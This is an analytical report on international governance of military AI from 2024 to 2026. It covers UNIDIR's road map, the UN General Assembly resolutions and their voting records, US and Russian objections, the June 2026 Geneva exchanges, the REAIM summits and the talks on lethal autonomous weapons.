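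The first and most ambitious step UNIDIR suggests is for states to begin with shared principles and later turn them into voluntary norms, perhaps as a code of conduct with technical documents on topics such as testing. Its model is the UN's programme on small arms, a political agreement with a separate instrument on tracing weapons. States could also notify each other of exercises that involve AI and report accidents and near-misses. UNIDIR leaves room for binding treaties on particular uses, such as autonomous weapons, but its proposal to start with principles and voluntary norms is close to South Korea's view that binding rules would be premature.

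UNIDIR is optimistic about agreement because states have already adopted AI principles by consensus, in texts such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact. Those texts mainly cover civilian technology, so they required few concessions from armed forces. The guiding principles of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are a better precedent. Reporting near-misses may be the hardest measure to agree on, because a government that reports one reveals a weakness to its rivals.

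The General Assembly acted on the first step when it agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Some work on helping governments build expertise had begun earlier. UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025* (2025) summarises two public webinars from March 2025, part of a series that South Korea funded. One of the two was about building this expertise.

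The tenth step also covers a subject that Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) had addressed in May in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a paper for the Global Commission launched at the summit in The Hague. Armies already control conduct through standing procedures, logbooks and after-action reports, which can be easier to change than a treaty.

### A ministry buys a decision-support system

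A defence ministry might want software that combines drone images with intercepted communications and ranks buildings as possible targets for an officer to approve or reject. Under UNIDIR's road map, before the ministry approaches a supplier, its national strategy should already list the uses of AI that the country will pursue or avoid, and an ethics board should assess a project this risky.

The call for tenders would require a risk assessment and reward safe design, and the contract would include training. Arguello (2026), in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, adds that the buyer should be able to audit the system, and warns that states importing the technology can become dependent on its suppliers. A ministry that needs the supplier's permission to read the logs or retest the model will struggle to carry out most of the later steps.

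The First Additional Protocol requires legal review of new weapons and of any new "means or method of warfare". A ministry could argue that software which only ranks buildings is neither. UNIDIR avoids this problem by recommending a similar review for AI-enabled capabilities in general, during development and again before deployment. Lawyers would have to examine data and algorithms as well as hardware, with few precedents to guide them. Experts still disagree about how often to repeat such a review and whether it should cover a system's safety as well as its legality.

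The ministry has to test the system in conditions like those where it will use it. Good results in a desert do not show that the software works in snow, so an ally's trials are of limited help. Testers should also try to deceive the software, for example by altering the images it receives, and check how it behaves once it is connected to other systems. An update to the model can make earlier results obsolete, so the ministry has to keep evaluating the system for as long as it is in service.

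Officers can err by trusting all of the system's suggestions or by ignoring them all. UNIDIR wants them to know how the system performed in tests and to practise with it in exercises against an active opponent. New procedures would make commanders answerable for what the system does, just as they are for their subordinates. The headquarters would keep logs and a way to override the software, and technical experts would join the investigation if a strike went wrong. When the system is retired, the ministry would destroy the data it no longer needs and make sure that the software does not reach an armed group.

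The road map sets no maximum error rate and no minimum time for examining a target. A ministry could complete all seven national steps and still give an officer only ten minutes to review a target list of forty buildings.

### What the evidence can show

Part of the road map is based on consultations. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) reports on meetings with officials from different regions and is good evidence that states understand the military domain differently. The road map also draws on UNIDIR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024), which accompanied the launch of the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, a series of expert meetings that South Korea and Microsoft supported. The rest is mostly legal and policy analysis. The case material consists of short illustrations of what could go wrong, some adapted from civilian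 AI, rather than detailed studies of military operations.

UNIDIR lists as sources 18 of its own publications and one external publication by two of the road map's authors. It bases the claim that AI could help commanders assess proportionality on the briefing note that Persi Paoli and Afina wrote earlier the same year. Readers who follow these references will not find independent confirmation, though a research institute can reasonably build on its own work.

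None of this can establish whether a given safeguard reduces civilian harm. A researcher would have to compare similar operations with and without the safeguard and know whom each strike had killed, and armed forces rarely release such records. Wrongful strikes could also increase even if the error rate fell. If legal review cut wrongful strikes from 5 in 100 to 2 in 100 while faster targeting raised the number of strikes from 100 to 400, wrongful strikes would rise from five to eight. The arguments for review, testing and training are still strong enough to justify adopting them, but they do not establish which a government with little money should pay for first.

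### The Centre of Excellence and its projects

In February 2026 UNIDIR published a second report on regional consultations, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026). It covers how to put principles into practice, including how to gain assurance that a system works and how to respond to incidents. According to UNIDIR, Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands convened the meetings, and France, Kenya and Pakistan hosted them. In June UNIDIR published a governance paper that drew on its March 2025 conference in Geneva.

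On 17 June UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, following a briefing with Switzerland and Pakistan the same day. The Centre brings the institute's existing work on AI under one name. UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026) also announces research on agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), on links with cyber and biological threats, and on proliferation. UNIDIR plans to publish a lexicon of AI security terms, which could be useful because resolution 79/239 leaves many terms undefined.

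UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said on 20 October that the Centre had received money from all five major nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France (Associated Press, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, ABC News, 2026). These governments disagree about what the UN should do. Russia wanted to keep the subject in existing bodies, and the United States voted against the 2025 follow-up resolution. Funding the research doesn't commit any of them to a rule, but it may make it harder for them to dismiss the results as partisan.

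Geiss also announced a forum that was due to open on 22 October. The Associated Press called it the first international forum for key players on military AI, but the REAIM summits and UNIDIR's own roundtable came earlier. UNIDIR describes the forum as consultative and invites governments, companies, international organisations, academics and civil society to take part. Geiss was vague about what it would do. In November UNIDIR announced an event on the Centre's first six months.

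UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched the guidelines for companies at the 2026 REAIM summit, before the Centre existed. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes them as voluntary. In October, Geiss said the institute was still developing them and would consult defence firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors that week. UNIDIR wants to influence companies because their choices on design, data, testing and maintenance affect how reliable a system is and how much harm it might do.

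Voluntary guidelines do little to restrain a company that ignores them. A defence ministry could change that by writing the guidelines into its contracts, which would give it a legal claim against a supplier that broke them. Without such clauses, careful companies may bear costs that their competitors avoid.

The Centre's work on armed groups addresses a danger that the resolution mentions only in its preamble. Geiss said these groups already use AI to plan and carry out operations and to manage logistics. Many of the tools they could adapt are commercial or open-source. The road map's advice on secure decommissioning could help keep military systems off the illegal market, but it would not stop a group from downloading a public model.

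## Votes, talks and follow-up resolutions, 2024 to 2026

The Netherlands and South Korea submitted new drafts on military AI to the First Committee in 2025 and 2026. The committee approved both, like their 2024 draft, by large majorities. The United States had sponsored the 2024 draft but voted against the 2025 one.

### The voting record

| Date | Body | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | First Committee | 165–2–6 |
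| 24 December 2024 | Plenary | 159–2–5 |
| 6 November 2025 | First Committee | 163–5–5 |
| 1 December 2025 | Plenary | 167–5–5 |
| 30 October 2026 | First Committee | 171 in favour |

Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) gives the 2024 vote totals. Russia voted against the 2024 resolution and Belarus abstained, as both governments recalled a year later. For the December 2025 vote, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists five votes against (Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and five abstentions (Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia). Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) gives 166 votes in favour at that year's committee stage, but the chair announced 163.

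The rise in plenary votes in favour, from 159 to 167, overstates the growth in support because only 166 states voted on Christmas Eve 2024, compared with 177 the following December. In committee, 173 states voted in each year, and the number in favour fell by two. The 171 votes in favour in October 2026 are the most so far.

The committee also voted separately on 14 paragraphs in 2025 and kept them all. The United States, Israel, Iran and Russia requested the votes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Operative paragraph 1, on international law, drew the most abstentions (12). Operative paragraph 10, which opened the planned talks to campaign groups and companies, received the fewest votes in favour (143) and the most against (four).

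### What resolution 80/58 added

The second resolution, 80/58, repeated much of the first. Its main addition was a decision to hold three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva in 2026, set out in operative paragraphs 9 and 10, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) quotes on its event page. States were to discuss the Secretary-General's report, proposals for norms, and next steps. All member and observer states could take part fully, and so could international organisations, the Red Cross, academics, civil society and industry. UNODA would then give the First Committee a written factual summary.

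The Dutch government presented the open format as a continuation of the wide consultation behind the 2025 report (Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80* (2025)). The Dutch representative told the committee that the sponsors proposed to go step by step and did not "presume a fixed endpoint", because some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out a national position (UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025)).

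Guterres had recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process". The exchanges were inclusive and dealt only with military AI, but they lasted just three days, too short to count as a process. The Assembly scheduled no second meeting and gave the participants no power to adopt recommendations. A factual summary records what delegations said without committing any of them to it. The Secretariat put the cost at $77,600, mostly for interpretation and documents, which was a little over half of its estimate for the 2025 report.

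### Why the United States changed sides

In explaining its vote on 6 November 2025, the American delegation said the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It argued that the resolution could start a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology and over American forces, and that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It also rejected international human rights law as irrelevant to the subject. It was still willing to discuss military AI with other countries outside the UN.

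The change of government in Washington in January 2025 probably explains most of this reversal. The wording of the two resolutions supports that inference. The 2024 draft already listed human rights law among the rules that apply, and the United States sponsored it anyway. The second draft added three days of talks, which may have made it harder to accept but gave the UN no control over anything.

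Later American decisions fit the same explanation. Vestner and Cleobury (2026) report in *AI in the Military Domain: Multilateralism at a Crossroad* that in 2026 the United States opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, again on grounds of sovereignty. They add that Washington has suspended work on its own Political Declaration, so its interest in talks outside the UN is also limited. The United States still accepts some UN forums on security technology, and it joined the consensus on a permanent UN mechanism for cybersecurity on the same day it voted against the AI resolution.

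The American argument about where the resolution might lead has some basis. Several governments want binding rules, and Guterres had asked for a lasting process. But the Assembly cannot legislate for its members, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Staying away also leaves the United States with less influence over what the others agree on.

### Russia's objections

Russia had opposed the initiative from the start, and its statement in November 2025 was much more detailed. In it, Russia repeated the criticism it had made of "responsible use" and the REAIM summits in its reply to the Secretary-General. It also complained that the sponsors had ignored other views, including its own proposal to analyse how existing law applies, and thought the draft exaggerated the dangers of AI.

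The rest of Russia's statement was about procedure. Russia saw little value in the Geneva exchanges because the Disarmament Commission could discuss the same questions at no extra cost. It asked how the organisers would structure the discussion, how observers would take part, and who would approve the final report. It pointed to UN consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, where it said a limited number of states had repeated well-known positions.

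Some of these complaints are stronger than others. Paragraph 10 does settle who may attend, and Russia voted against it. A factual summary by the Secretariat does not obviously need governments' approval, although delegations often argue over what such summaries leave out. The warning about repetition was reasonable, because the sponsors had given the meeting no task beyond exchanging views.

Belarus, which also preferred existing bodies, objected that the text lacked clear definitions and did not distinguish between types of weapons, such as conventional and chemical. Iran abstained on the resolution as a whole and said it would vote against four paragraphs, mainly because of the phrase "responsible application".

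### Reservations among the supporters

Several states that voted in favour disliked parts of the text. India abstained on the two paragraphs that mention human rights law, arguing that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that India accepts no human rights obligations there. The United States made a similar argument about the same paragraphs and probably cast the only vote against operative paragraph 1, since Russia had said it would abstain. The Indian and US position conflicts with the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which held that the right to life continues to apply in war and that humanitarian law determines which killings are arbitrary.

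Mexico abstained on some paragraphs because states had not agreed on what "responsible" means and, in its view, the sponsors had prejudged the question. It also regretted the sponsors' resistance to clear references to meaningful human control. Egypt belonged to the core group of states that helped the sponsors with the text but still found its treatment of human control inadequate. It wanted the dangers of military AI to take priority over the opportunities and the resolution to apply international law in full to every military use.

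These reservations conflict. The changes that Egypt and Mexico wanted would have made the text harder for Russia to accept, and probably for India too if they had strengthened the human rights language. The large majorities therefore show that most states want the discussion to continue, but they are poor evidence that the same states would accept a particular rule.

### The summits after Seoul

The sponsors continued the REAIM summits alongside the UN process. In September 2025 the Global Commission they had announced in The Hague (GC REAIM) published its *Strategic Guidance Report* (2025). The report covers the military context, the technical characteristics of AI, the life cycle of a system, how armed forces use it, and the consequences for peace and security. The commission's advice does not bind governments.

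Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026. Reportedly, 35 states signed its outcome document, compared with at least 61 in Seoul. If the figure of 35 is right, support for the summits' texts fell while the UN resolution kept its majority. But the signatures and votes measure different things, because signing a summit document means accepting a list of principles, while a vote for resolution 80/58 was mainly a vote for three days of talks.

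Some observers had expected A Coruña to be the last summit, according to Vestner and Cleobury. Kenya then announced a fourth at the Geneva meeting in June, to be held in Nairobi in April 2027. One practical advantage of the summits over most UN meetings is that companies attend. Their main weakness is still the exclusion of Russia.

### Three days in Geneva

The informal exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. The agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists 13 sessions over 18 hours. The organisers started with terminology and asked what "military domain" and "responsibility" mean, two questions that the first resolution had left open. They then gave three sessions to the life cycle of a military AI system:

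- The first covered the stages from pre-design to testing, with a speaker from Microsoft.
- The second dealt with deployment and use, including decision-support systems, with speakers from the Red Cross and the University of Southern Denmark.
- The third covered sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning, with a co-founder of the drone maker ideaForge among the speakers.

Other sessions covered the links between AI and biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and help for countries that lack expertise. The speakers also included researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing and from the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy. The organisers had scheduled one hour for proposals on norms and two for next steps, both on the last day. Vestner and Cleobury write that, in practice, the meeting was essentially about which forum should come next.

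The United States did not attend, but participants heard about its Maven Smart System, which American forces used to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026 (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Many speakers repeated familiar warnings about the speed of decisions and unintended escalation, and many participants insisted on human control over nuclear weapons.

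The proposed remedies ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary measures, such as exchanging information or pledging to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Such a pledge would be easy to make but very hard to check, because an outsider cannot tell from a strike whether the officer chose the target or accepted an AI system's suggestion. A ban on AI in targeting would be hard to check for the same reason, and it would also require the leading military powers to give up systems they are already using in war.

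Participants reached no consensus on any of these measures. Russia opposed anything binding but did not object to further talks, provided that they worked by consensus and included all the major powers. In its working paper and its statement, it proposed holding them in the Disarmament Commission. China supported a new UN process and accused the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, and the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-jin, suggested that states spend the following months considering what the Assembly should do in the autumn.

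### Could the talks become a permanent forum?

Most states in Geneva wanted a new UN process open to all, and many favoured an open-ended working group. Vestner and Cleobury support this idea. They argue that military AI is now discussed in too many places, which scatters effort and loses momentum, and that one universal process could serve as a "center of gravity". They propose that the working group focus on particular topics and produce recommendations.

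The case for wider membership is good. Only the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can vote in the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, and the group's mandate does not cover most military AI. A working group of the General Assembly would give all 193 members a seat and could address decision-support systems directly.

The open-ended working group that discussed security in the use of information technology from 2021 to 2025 also offers a precedent. It adopted its final report by consensus, and on 6 November 2025 the First Committee approved the resulting permanent mechanism without a vote. The United States, Russia and Iran all accepted this. The comparison has limits, because states had argued about cybersecurity at the UN for some 25 years by then, and Iran complained even then that they still disagreed about how international law applies.

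Choosing a decision rule is harder than choosing a forum. A working group that needs consensus might attract Russia and, under a later government, the United States, but it could also produce very little. In 2026 the Disarmament Commission, which works by consensus, could not meet formally because the United States opposed one agenda item. A group that decides by majority could finish a text, but the states with the most advanced military AI might ignore it.

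Vestner and Cleobury reply to concerns about the American absence that a process is universal if every state can join, whether or not every state does. That is a fair answer to the charge that such a forum would lack legitimacy, but it is less convincing for practical measures. An agreement to notify rivals of exercises, or to report accidents involving AI, is most useful between forces that might fight each other, and it does little if one of them has not joined.

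A new forum would also compete with existing ones for diplomats' time. Small delegations already struggle to follow UN groups on biological weapons, cybersecurity and outer space. The sponsors intend to continue the summits, and major military powers want LAWS to stay under the Convention. The Geneva exchanges could well lead to a standing forum on military AI, but it is unlikely to be the only place where states discuss the subject.

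### The third resolution and its "structured dialogue"

The First Committee approved the third text on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour. This only recommended the text to the plenary, although Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, a report on the South Korean government's website, says the UN "adopted" it.

The new element is a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The name suggests something more organised than the informal exchanges but less ambitious than the open-ended working group that many states had favoured in June. If so, the sponsors again chose a small step, and the timing suggests they did so to keep their majority together while the future of the LAWS talks was unsettled. The dialogue's value will depend on how often it meets, who may speak, and whether participants can agree on recommendations or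 only have the Secretariat record their views.

Nguyen also calls the text the "first and only U.N. resolution of its kind". That is correct if "its kind" means resolutions on military AI as a whole, but the Assembly has also adopted resolutions on specific military uses of AI. On 1 December 2025, the day it adopted resolution 80/58, it also adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons (Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) gives the number). It adopted another on LAWS the same day, by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions.

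The nuclear resolution is narrower than the Dutch and Korean one and much firmer. In it, the Assembly demanded that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems that command them. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia and the United States voted against it, as did France and the United Kingdom, which had not opposed resolution 80/58. The comparison gives only a rough idea of how much support the Dutch and Korean sponsors might lose by using firmer language on human control, because governments also divide over nuclear disarmament for reasons unrelated to AI.

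Vestner and Cleobury had expected many states to wait for the Convention's review conference, from 16 to 20 November, before committing to a new process on military AI. The LAWS talks that month ended with an agreement to hold more talks and no firm commitment to restrict the weapons, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers had weakened the text, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.
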